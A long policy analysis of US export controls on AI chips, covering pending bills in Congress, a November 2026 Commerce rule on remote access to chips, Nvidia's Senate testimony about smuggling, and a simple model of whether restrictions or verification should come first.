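
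The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to what reformers want. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text gave the Commerce Department up to a year, compared with 180 days in Cotton's original, to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism had to use techniques feasible at the time of enactment. Commerce could choose among several methods, including location signals, statements by companies and inspections.

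That choice could make the Act much stronger or much weaker. If Commerce accepted company statements alone, a buyer willing to forge documents could forge those too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the March text called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger who admits he or she has no legal experience, but the objection is sound, and the Super Micro case supports it. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise inspections in its regulations.

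The Act would stop companies from exporting chips that lacked an approved mechanism, but it would not ban chip sales to any new country. It would move much of the cost of checking to manufacturers, though BIS would still have to investigate every report of a missing chip.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales more directly. BIS already refuses to let Blackwell chips go to China, so a ban might change little at first. It would mainly prevent the president, for at least 18 months, from allowing Blackwell sales as Trump allowed sales of the H20 and H200. That would give allies and companies some of the consistency they have lacked, but the White House could no longer offer Blackwells to Beijing in trade talks. The ban would not cover the H200, which BIS could still license (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

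As Feith described the bill in June, Commerce would have to notify Congress and certify its decision before approving a sensitive chip licence, while exports to trusted allies would move faster. The notification and certification requirements would add work for a licensing unit that has lost nearly a fifth of its staff, though faster exports to allies could remove some.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. It would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. If they didn't, Washington would use its authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that negotiators had softened the bill but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with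 new China chip restrictions*).

Reformers also want an agreement with allies, but they would be uneasy about getting one by threat. The threat might push a reluctant government to negotiate, as American pressure apparently did with the Dutch in 2023. It could also provoke a quarrel like the one that followed the sanctions on European companies in the 1980s. Either way, someone has to negotiate, and by spring 2026 the BIS office that worked with allied governments on export controls had no staff.

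### How much remote access should BIS control?

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS clear authority over remote use, but it would not ban anything by itself. Since 2009, BIS has said in several advisory opinions that it generally cannot control cloud services, so a Chinese company may be able to rent chips that it could not buy. In November 2026 BIS issued a remote-access rule without waiting for Congress, and the defence bill would also require a licence rule for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire.

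The disagreement in Congress is over which services the new authority should cover. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, compares three kinds:

- Infrastructure services rent out the machines, and the customer installs and runs its own software. A Chinese company could use one to train a model from scratch.
- Platform services manage the machines for the customer, who supplies the data and can still train a model.
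- Software services provide a finished program, such as an online office suite or an AI chatbot.

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure services, and applies only to governments, companies and people connected to a short list of places, including China and Russia. IAPS thinks the bill's definition of covered services is too narrow, because a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. This gap is serious because the company would only have to switch products, perhaps without changing providers.

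The House version covers a foreign person's access over a network to any item under the export rules, if the commerce secretary finds that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie reads this as covering both infrastructure and software services, though perhaps not all of them, because the secretary must make that finding. IAPS warns that such a broad definition could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. The definition might also give BIS clear authority to decide who abroad may use an American AI model.

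In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic that led the company to switch off two models. The order relied on rules about military-intelligence users that were not written for AI models. IAPS found it unclear whether the order covered people who used the models online without receiving a copy, but Anthropic acted as if it did. A broad law could make such orders more common, though careful drafting could set limits on them.

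IAPS recommends covering infrastructure and platform services and applying the law only to goods on the Commerce Department's control list. That seems the best of the three options for controlling chips, because it covers the services customers can use to train models and excludes most finished software. It wouldn't settle what BIS may do about access to AI models. IAPS suggests Congress could address that directly by including software services with clear limits.

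IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and calculates that this would raise its computing power by about 60 per cent. That percentage implies a starting total of about 1.1 million, close to Epoch's figure for the chips China had without smuggling. If the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips are included in the starting total, the increase is about 38 per cent. In either case, rented chips may matter as much as smuggled ones. A location check would flag almost none of the rented chips, because they are where they are supposed to be.

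### Would tracking drive buyers away?

CSIS makes the main case against building controls into chips, arguing that foreign governments and companies may distrust hardware that reports to the United States and look for suppliers that seem more neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device backed by the National Security Agency in the 1990s that would have given the government access to users' keys. Foreign companies responded by advertising alternatives as more private. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried that the United States could control it through its software.

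In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks". The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoors. China made the accusation when tracking was not yet a legal requirement, but a requirement would make Nvidia's denial harder to believe.

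Supporters of the Act reply that the draft covered only powerful data-centre chips and did not require a kill switch. The checks need not collect customers' data or slow the chip. A location signal is also far less intrusive than the Clipper chip because it shows where the hardware is without giving anyone access to what the customer does with it.

This answers the objection to location checks better than it answers fears about features that might be required later. The May 2025 text directed Commerce and the Defense Department to study additional features, such as a way to slow a chip down, and Commerce could then require them within two years. A foreign buyer could accept location checks today and still worry that the next software update would let Washington disable its data centre. Congress could reduce that fear by permanently ruling out remote shutdown.

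The commercial risk also depends on whether buyers can get comparable chips elsewhere. CSIS doesn't name a European or Israeli company with a chip that rivals Nvidia's, and Huawei could not supply the world at its estimated output, so most customers would probably accept a location check in the short term. The risk would grow if competitors improved, which is a reason to keep the system limited and let allied governments help run it. China's response is poor evidence of how other customers would react, because Beijing also held back the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers.

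CSIS proposes that the government's standards institute test the technology before Congress makes it mandatory. In the meantime, companies that volunteered for checks would get faster licensing. BIS could then spend less time on those companies and more on everyone else, though the companies most likely to smuggle chips would be the least likely to volunteer.

### Feith's case for passing the bills together

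Feith urged senators to pass all four bills, along with one against copying American AI models and another to keep Chinese equipment out of subsidised American chip factories. Feith called the package "interlocking and complementary" because each bill blocks a different route. AI OVERWATCH covers chips sold directly to China, the Chip Security Act smuggling, the Remote Access Security Act rented computing, and the MATCH Act the machines China needs to make its own chips.

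The argument is strongest where one route can replace another. A Chinese company that loses access to smuggled chips can rent computing power in Malaysia, and a company that can no longer rent has more reason to smuggle. If Congress closed only one of these routes, it might face political opposition to the new control without much reducing China's computing power. A reformer could also support the package because the Chip Security Act would give BIS a way to find out whether the other restrictions were working.

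But even if Congress passed the bills together, they might take effect at different times. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline for chip tracking, and the 18-month Blackwell ban begins when the bill becomes law, tracking might overlap with only the last six months of the ban. Talks with allies could take longer. Congress sets BIS's budget in a spending bill separate from the defence bill, and it had not yet passed that spending bill.

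## November 2026: the remote-access rule and the Nvidia hearing

BIS filed a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, before Congress had settled the agency's authority over rented chips. The rule took effect three days later, in the week of President Trump's trip to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before.

Jensen Huang had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Intelligence officials also reportedly suspect Alice Huang of connections to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had not believed either allegation and had never given her confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026).

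Megaspeed is in Singapore, and until November an exporter generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to a company there unless the company had a Chinese parent or the exporter knew of a forbidden use. If the allegations are true, Megaspeed could order its chips without BIS examining any application, much like the buyer in the Super Micro case.

Officials had started on the rule well before the scandal, although Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, reported on 31 August that Washington was considering limits on remote use. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes a long-expected rule that could help the department answer its critics, which suggests that the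 scandal affected the timing at most.

The administration was divided over how to regulate foreign sales of advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), hints at this by describing the bureau's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen such a thing before. In the same few weeks that the White House was tightening the controls, it was also supporting Huang, their best-known critic. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice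 during his absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return.

### How the rule reaches rented chips

In advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, BIS treated rented computing power as outside the export rules. The new rule narrows this position considerably but does not completely reverse it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

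BIS did this by regulating the chips according to who will use them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and it covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary.

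The licence requirement can also arise after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the new use. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the requirement either. A manufacturer abroad is normally exempt from American export rules if American parts make up a small enough share of the product, but BIS has withdrawn that exemption here for anyone who knows of a forbidden use.

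The other parts of the rule concern shipments, chip factories and the old licensing system.

| Part | What changes | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Licence needed to supply chips for data centres that give significant computing power to Chinese and other listed countries' companies | Commercial recommender systems |
| Five countries | Licence needed for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with U.S. headquarters or a U.S. parent, if the supplier files monthly reports |
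| Chip factories and packagers | Fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip | Depends on where the designer or its parent is based |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS removes most of it, including the control on model weights | The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips keeps its worldwide reach |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the licence requirements that the Diffusion Rule had replaced for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia.

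The rule's section on chip factories tightens the checks that McGuire and Feith feared BIS had stopped enforcing on orders for AI chips. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is an AI chip that needs a licence unless the factory shows otherwise. The rule now removes some of the ways a factory can do this when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. BIS knew about this gap from Huawei's orders at TSMC.

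### About 760 H100s

BIS defines a significant volume of computing power as more than 12 million TPP. Dividing this by an H100's TPP gives the threshold in H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit is the same for H200s, somewhere between 190 and 380 for the faster B300s, and about 5,000 for H20s.

This threshold is low for the industry, at about 1.5 per cent of DeepSeek's reported stock of chips in early 2025. A company that ran 758 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. It could train a useful model this way but could not keep up with companies that repeat such runs every few weeks.

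BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as though they were one facility. An operator therefore cannot get under the limit by splitting a service between linked sites. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them as one, and to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

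The Diffusion Rule limited which models a foreign customer could train and take away, so data centre operators had to know what the customer was making. The 2026 rule mostly requires them to know who the customer is and how many chips it uses. Cloud companies already record chip use for billing. But BIS has given up its specific licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models.

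### Acting before public comment

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. In October 2022, BIS also put a rule into effect before the comment period ended, and it defended doing so by citing the risk of stockpiling. That defence is stronger for some parts of the 2026 rule than for others.

It works well for shipments to the five countries. With two months' notice of a licence requirement, a data centre in Malaysia would have had a strong reason to buy chips immediately, and so would a smuggler. SemiAnalysis estimated the suspicious trade in servers at $11 billion or more for 2026, or about $1.8 billion every 60 days. Publishing a draft would probably have increased that rate during the comment period.

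The defence is weaker for rented computing. A Chinese company with two months' warning could have rented more chips and trained models faster, but BIS itself allowed nearly as much. A data centre already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue, which is a month longer than the comment period. BIS could have restricted new shipments at once, published the terms for existing rentals as a proposal, and still ended unlicensed rentals at about the same time.

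The rule was not much of a surprise either, since Wang had reported on 31 August that officials were considering remote-access limits. If they had published a draft that day, a 60-day comment period would have closed on 30 October, more than two weeks before BIS filed the rule. A hawk can fairly answer that a draft would have told buyers more than the press report did. Buyers who read that Washington was "weighing" limits did not know the threshold or the countries, and Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had generally expected some of the provisions but not others.

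Morrison Foerster most encourages comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, which are also where BIS most needs them. Operators know how their networks are connected, and a slightly wrong definition could cover two sites that merely back up each other's files, or miss two that train a model together. If BIS reads the comments as soon as the comment period closes, it will have 29 days to correct the definition before operators must hold a licence. It has not moved that fast before. When it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November, it had still not considered comments from the year before.

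So the case for acting first is good for the chips but rather poor for the rentals. BIS put both in one rule and treated most of the rule as equally urgent.

### What hawks gained

Hawks had wanted BIS to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around the chip ban. Without a licence, those companies could now rent the 670,000 H100-equivalents in the reports that IAPS cited only by spreading their business over almost 900 separate, unlinked data centres, each just under the threshold. Some will surely try this on a smaller scale. But the rule makes large-scale renting hard to hide, even if BIS never detects the small cases.

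Hawks can also be pleased with the licence requirement for Southeast Asia. Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case would both have needed a licence under it. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and said it could put the companies involved on the Entity List. Feith had wanted this kind of pressure on uncooperative governments.

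Hawks got less than they wanted, because BIS will review applications to serve Chinese companies case by case instead of presuming denial. If the administration wanted to use rented computing in trade talks with Beijing, it could approve the licences without changing the rule, as it did with the H200.

### What reformers doubt

Case-by-case review is also the reformers' biggest worry, but their concern is whether BIS has the staff to do it. For each application, BIS has to find out who the customer's ultimate parent is, how much computing power the customer will get, which other sites are linked to the data centre and what the customer plans to do with the chips. Its licensing staff is depleted, and a single export control officer covers four of the five newly restricted countries along with the rest of their region.

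The deadline makes this worse, because data centres must obtain a licence within the 90 days, not just apply for one. In early 2025, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies. If BIS takes that long over a data centre in Malaysia, the operator had to apply by 3 December, two weeks after the rule took effect. Most applications from Malaysia will be harder to review than those from Canada. BIS could extend the deadline or hurry the reviews, but either would be a poor start for a control that depends on careful judgement.

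Ownership is another difficulty. BIS requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A large cloud company can do this. A small Indonesian one may have no good way to trace a customer through three holding companies, so it may drop anyone who looks Chinese, as Crosignani and colleagues found American suppliers doing. On its face, the licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, which gives Chinese founders a reason to set up an independent parent company in Singapore. The customer checks might reveal such an arrangement without making it illegal.

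The Treasury's part in writing the rule may help, because much of its sanctions work is tracing hidden owners, and Chung had already recommended that BIS copy its methods. But the Treasury will not process the licences. The rule directs companies' questions to two BIS officials, who have to explain a text that other departments wrote. Reformers want the people who enforce a rule to help design it, so that somebody asks early whether the agency can do the work. The public record does not show whether anyone at BIS was asked that question.

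The rule threatens the five governments but offers them nothing in return for their consent. The Diffusion Rule let a country double its national cap by signing an agreement. Under the 2026 rule, a company in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence while an American company in the same city does not, and Malaysia has no stated way to get off the list. Local officials have the best chance of noticing a warehouse full of dummy servers, but the rule gives them little reason to look, other than fear of what Washington might do if they don't. That fear may be enough, though it took two years of talks to work on the Dutch.

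The legal basis is also uncertain. IAPS had argued that existing law did not clearly cover rented computing, a gap that the Remote Access Security Act would close. BIS stays closer to its ordinary powers by attaching conditions to the chips than it would by licensing cloud services directly. But for sites that already have their chips, BIS threatens "future export restrictions", which are a serious threat to operators that expect to buy Nvidia's next generation but much less of one to operators that have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November. If BIS tried to punish those operators, they could cite its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

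### Routes the rule leaves open

The oddest gap is in the United States, where a Chinese company may still build a data centre and use it from abroad, as SemiAnalysis points out in the article by Nanos and colleagues. The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover a chip shipped from California to a data centre in Texas. BIS has thus made it harder for a Chinese company to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor than to own them in Dallas. This makes some sense, because American police can enter a building in Dallas. But the company can send a model trained there to Beijing over the internet in minutes, and the rule has removed the one control specific to exporting a closed model's weights.

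Nanos and colleagues also believe that the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips, which buyers acquire domestically and then re-export, though outsiders cannot check this. If they are right, the new licence requirement for Southeast Asia covers the re-export but not the domestic purchase, which needs no licence.

The exemption for recommender systems could be large. These are the programs that decide which products an online shop displays or which video comes next, and BIS says they do not pose the same threat. Chinese shopping and social media companies run them on a huge scale and also develop AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips in Thailand that it really does use to recommend videos, then use them at night to train a model. To detect this, the data centre would have to monitor what its customer runs, and the software for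 recognising AI training is unproven against customers who disguise their work.

A company could also avoid needing a licence by splitting its rentals, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators to get 7,000. The sites might count as linked if the company connected them for a single training run, but the rule depends on what the supplier knows, and the operators might not know about one another. Satellites might also miss such sites, since 760 H100s draw only about 1.1 megawatts.

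Smugglers can also move to another country, as they did after 2023. The secretary's power to add countries should help BIS respond sooner, but someone will still have to notice the shift, for example if India's imports of AI servers triple for no obvious reason.

### Cancelled shipments and a threat from Beijing

The rule affected trade within a week. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and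 that banks had suspended loans for related projects.

Much of this is ordinary compliance, since hardly any buyer could have obtained a licence in a week. But the rule exempts American companies that build in these countries, so if Nvidia stopped their orders too, it gave up sales that the law allows.

The banks' response is more relevant to the dispute over timing. Lenders were already refusing to finance data centres for Chinese tenants before BIS had hired an inspector or reviewed an application. This is good evidence for the hawks' view that a restriction can have a large effect before the agency is ready to enforce it, at least where legitimate companies need credit and future supplies from Nvidia. It is weaker evidence about smugglers, who tend not to borrow from banks under their own names.

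The sales by operators risk supplying smugglers, because these companies suddenly need to get rid of thousands of advanced chips and the buyers with most reason to pay well are in China. A resale within one of the five countries now needs a licence, but BIS has no register of where the chips are. Location checks would have helped, but the Chip Security Act would not cover these chips because it would apply only to exports after its deadline.

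The day after BIS filed the rule, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in Chinese companies' business with other countries, and said that the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry called for consultation and promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. The warning came days before the two presidents were to meet, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

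The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, part of the trade truce, ends on 10 January, nine days before comments on the remote-access rule close. This gives the ministry an obvious opportunity: China could offer to extend the truce in return for a higher threshold or generous licences. If Washington accepted, the two governments would settle the terms of the control before BIS had read data centre operators' comments.

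### The hearing of 3 December

Huang had returned as chief executive when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 3 December, two days after more than 11 hours of closed questioning in the House. He told Senator Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Mollman reports. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) reports that he was under oath and continued to deny that Nvidia had knowingly broken the law.

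The admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few people outside Nvidia still doubted after the Super Micro indictment. Huang gave no figure for the amount smuggled in his written statement, so Epoch's estimate is as uncertain as before.

In a carefully limited denial, Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. A company's beliefs matter for its legal liability, but his statement could be true even if customers Nvidia trusted had diverted a great many chips. After the hearing, Nvidia will find it harder to claim it had no reason to expect smuggling, although a general belief that some customers smuggle is still not knowledge about a particular order.

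In the same statement, Huang said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He said he had nonetheless come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and he offered to share information with the government. This is close to the reformers' diagnosis, although Huang had spent years arguing for more sales. It also suits Nvidia, because it shifts part of the responsibility to an agency that lacks the staff to take it on. If Fleet Intelligence is the location software that Nvidia has made optional for its customers, the company could do more by itself than he implied.

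Huang still made the sales advocates' case. The first principle in his statement was that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The second was that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A hawk could agree with the second principle, but it would allow very large sales to China as long as American sales were larger. The volume limit on the H200 works the same way.

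Senators of both parties were hostile. Scott said companies evade the controls through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds", and told Nvidia to preserve every potentially relevant document (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted subpoenas for members of Nvidia's board. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, attributed Huang's mistakes to arrogance.

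Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. She put equal weight on the government's role, asking why officials had let him endanger national security for profit. Her question was the more useful one for policy, because Nvidia needed the administration's permission to sell the H20 and the H200, and BIS left the status of Chinese subsidiaries abroad unclear for a year.

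The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask him how many applications BIS has received under the remote-access rule, how many people are available to read them, and why his department did not write the rule.

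## When the two approaches help each other and when they conflict

Hawks and reformers could support every measure in the defence bill and still disagree about which should take effect first. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what that disagreement depends on.

Suppose Chinese companies would otherwise buy 1 million H100-equivalents a year. A ban without good verification lets 40 per cent of them through, so it denies China 600,000 a year. With good verification, which takes a year to build, a ban lets through only 10 per cent and denies China 900,000. Washington could restrict now and never build verification, wait a year and start both together, or restrict now and add verification a year later. The last row of the table shows a pessimistic version of acting early, in which Washington loses so much foreign cooperation over the ban that it denies China only 500,000 chips a year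 from the second year on.

| Total denied to China, in millions of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now, no verification | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Wait a year, then restrict with verification | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Restrict now, add verification after a year | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Restrict now, lose later cooperation | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

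Waiting overtakes an unverified ban after three years. But restricting now and adding verification later keeps a permanent lead of 600,000 chips over waiting. Waiting makes sense only if the early ban damages the later verification. In the last row it does, and waiting overtakes restricting first after two and a half years.

The damage has to be fairly large, though. If d is the number of chips denied each year after an early ban has cost some cooperation, waiting overtakes after this many years:

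1 + 600,000 ÷ (900,000 − d)

If d is 800,000, waiting takes seven years to catch up. For waiting to be ahead within five years, d has to be below 750,000, so acting early must reduce what a verified ban would have achieved by more than a sixth. Irritating an ally would do that only if the ally stopped doing something that matters.

### How long the wait would be

The model also assumes that governance takes a year to build. Under its leakage rates, waiting catches up with an unverified ban after three times the length of the delay, which means six years for a two-year delay and nine for a three-year delay.

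A year is a realistic timeline for the verification methods that Avellar and Grunewald rated, but an optimistic one for reaching international agreement. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement take an average of three years to adopt a new or revised control, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, and Russia can block any proposal.

A well-verified ban may also leak more than 10 per cent, since nobody has tried verification on this scale. At 20 per cent, waiting a year takes four years to catch up with an unverified ban, and at 30 per cent it takes seven. But an unverified ban may leak more over time. Chatham House describes a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. If the unverified ban's leakage rose by ten percentage points a year, waiting would overtake it after about two years and five months.

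### Why each approach needs the other

Reformers are right that a ban depends on verification. Ansari points out that the chip controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips diverted through third countries, and stop a forbidden buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities.

But verification also depends on restrictions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to finish verification first. Inspectors need a record of which chips should be in a data centre, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS does hold the quantities and users listed in licence applications and export filings, and it requires logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with a special approved status. A licence requirement therefore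 produces some of the records inspectors need, and it also gives buyers a reason to let inspectors in.

Location checks are an exception, because Congress can require them on exported chips without banning sales to any new country. Reformers could build that part of the system first without giving up much.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further than most hawks. It recommends closer tracking of chips and a presumption of denial for every country that is not a close U.S. ally. If fewer countries and data centre operators hold advanced chips, fewer of them have to take part in a future inspection system. The paper concedes that this may not be politically feasible. The much milder AI Diffusion Rule still offended India, Israel and Poland, and an inspection system would eventually need governments like these to cooperate.

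### Does acting early cost cooperation?

The best recent evidence that it does is the case of Nexperia, which makes cheap chips for cars. The company is based in the Netherlands but belongs to a Chinese group, Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government used emergency powers from the Cold War to take control of the company and then suspended its chief executive.

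*The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) cites court documents reporting that Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an American exemption if it removed its chief executive. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, more than 70 per cent of which go through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that they might have to close factories. The United States then suspended the Affiliates Rule in its truce with China, and the Dutch reversed their takeover of Nexperia in January 2026.

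Tan expects allies who are harmed by American decisions they have no say in to stop cooperating eventually. Tan also thinks the H200 sales made the problem worse, because making an H200 requires the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Netherlands gave up selling to China. This is still a prediction, and Tan does not name a control that the Dutch have dropped.

Washington's decision to go first in October 2022 did not prevent the Netherlands and Japan from joining. Both countries followed the American chip rule with their own controls in 2023 and added more in early 2025, according to *The Case for Export-Control Diplomacy*, an essay on Eric Vandenbroeck's website. They were cautious, however, and neither explicitly named China as the target of its 2023 controls, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks.

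At first, the October 2022 rule mainly reduced American companies' sales, while the Affiliates Rule put a Dutch company at risk, and Washington suspended it after the Dutch had already acted. CSIS argues that trading controls away makes allies harder to recruit, because they fear being "left holding the bag" when Washington drops them. The damage seems to come more from surprising allies and reversing course than from acting early. A government can avoid both without waiting a year. Sharing plans with allies before a rule takes effect, as Tan proposes, might delay the rule by only weeks, provided that officials keep the plans from Chinese buyers.

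Coalitions are still valuable. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf (2023) judged the 38-country controls on Russia far more effective than American controls on foreign-made goods would have been alone. He does not favor waiting in general, since he and Rasser had defended acting before the Dutch in 2022. But the Russia controls are a limited precedent, because those governments were responding to an invasion in Europe and most of them have more trade to lose with China than they had with Russia.

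### Buying time, and running out of it

Many supporters of early restriction say it buys time. In *Back & Forth 5*, a published exchange on export controls, Macchiavelli raises the familiar objections about lost sales and Chinese self-sufficiency. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that the controls have slowed China, and cite Chinese AI developers who pay twice the market price for smuggled chips. But they concede that "buying time is valuable only if the United States uses it".

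Those who would restrict first want to use the time that controls buy to invest and innovate. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise supports combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Reformers would use the time to build an agency that can enforce the controls.

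By that measure, Washington has wasted much of that time. Four years after the October 2022 rule, BIS had fewer people than in 2024, its office for working with allies was empty, and no law required exported chips to report their location. This record is a serious objection to the promise to fix the gaps later. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because officials who did not build verification during four years of restrictions might not have built it during four years without them. Waiting would be better only if the delay itself led officials to build verification. If it didn't, waiting would deny China no chips, while an unverified ban would still deny it 600,000 a year.

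The time that export controls provide can also run out early. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) criticizes the Biden and Trump administrations for making these policies with little bipartisan support from Congress, which leaves the policies subject to each president's whims. A hawk who wants the time to last therefore has good reason to want a law, even if a regulation would be quicker.

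Others argue for acting early because they worry more about AI itself than about China getting ahead. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop or slow advanced AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. The proposed system would ban the largest training runs, move big groups of chips into monitored data centres, and let rival governments check each other's compliance. It would fail if too many chips had gone to places nobody could find.

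Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Several are relevant to whether restrictions or governance should come first.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| They lose track of existing chips | With difficulty |
| Chip production spreads until they cannot track it | With difficulty |
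| Researchers find ways to train models with much less computing power | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| States refuse international inspections | Yes |

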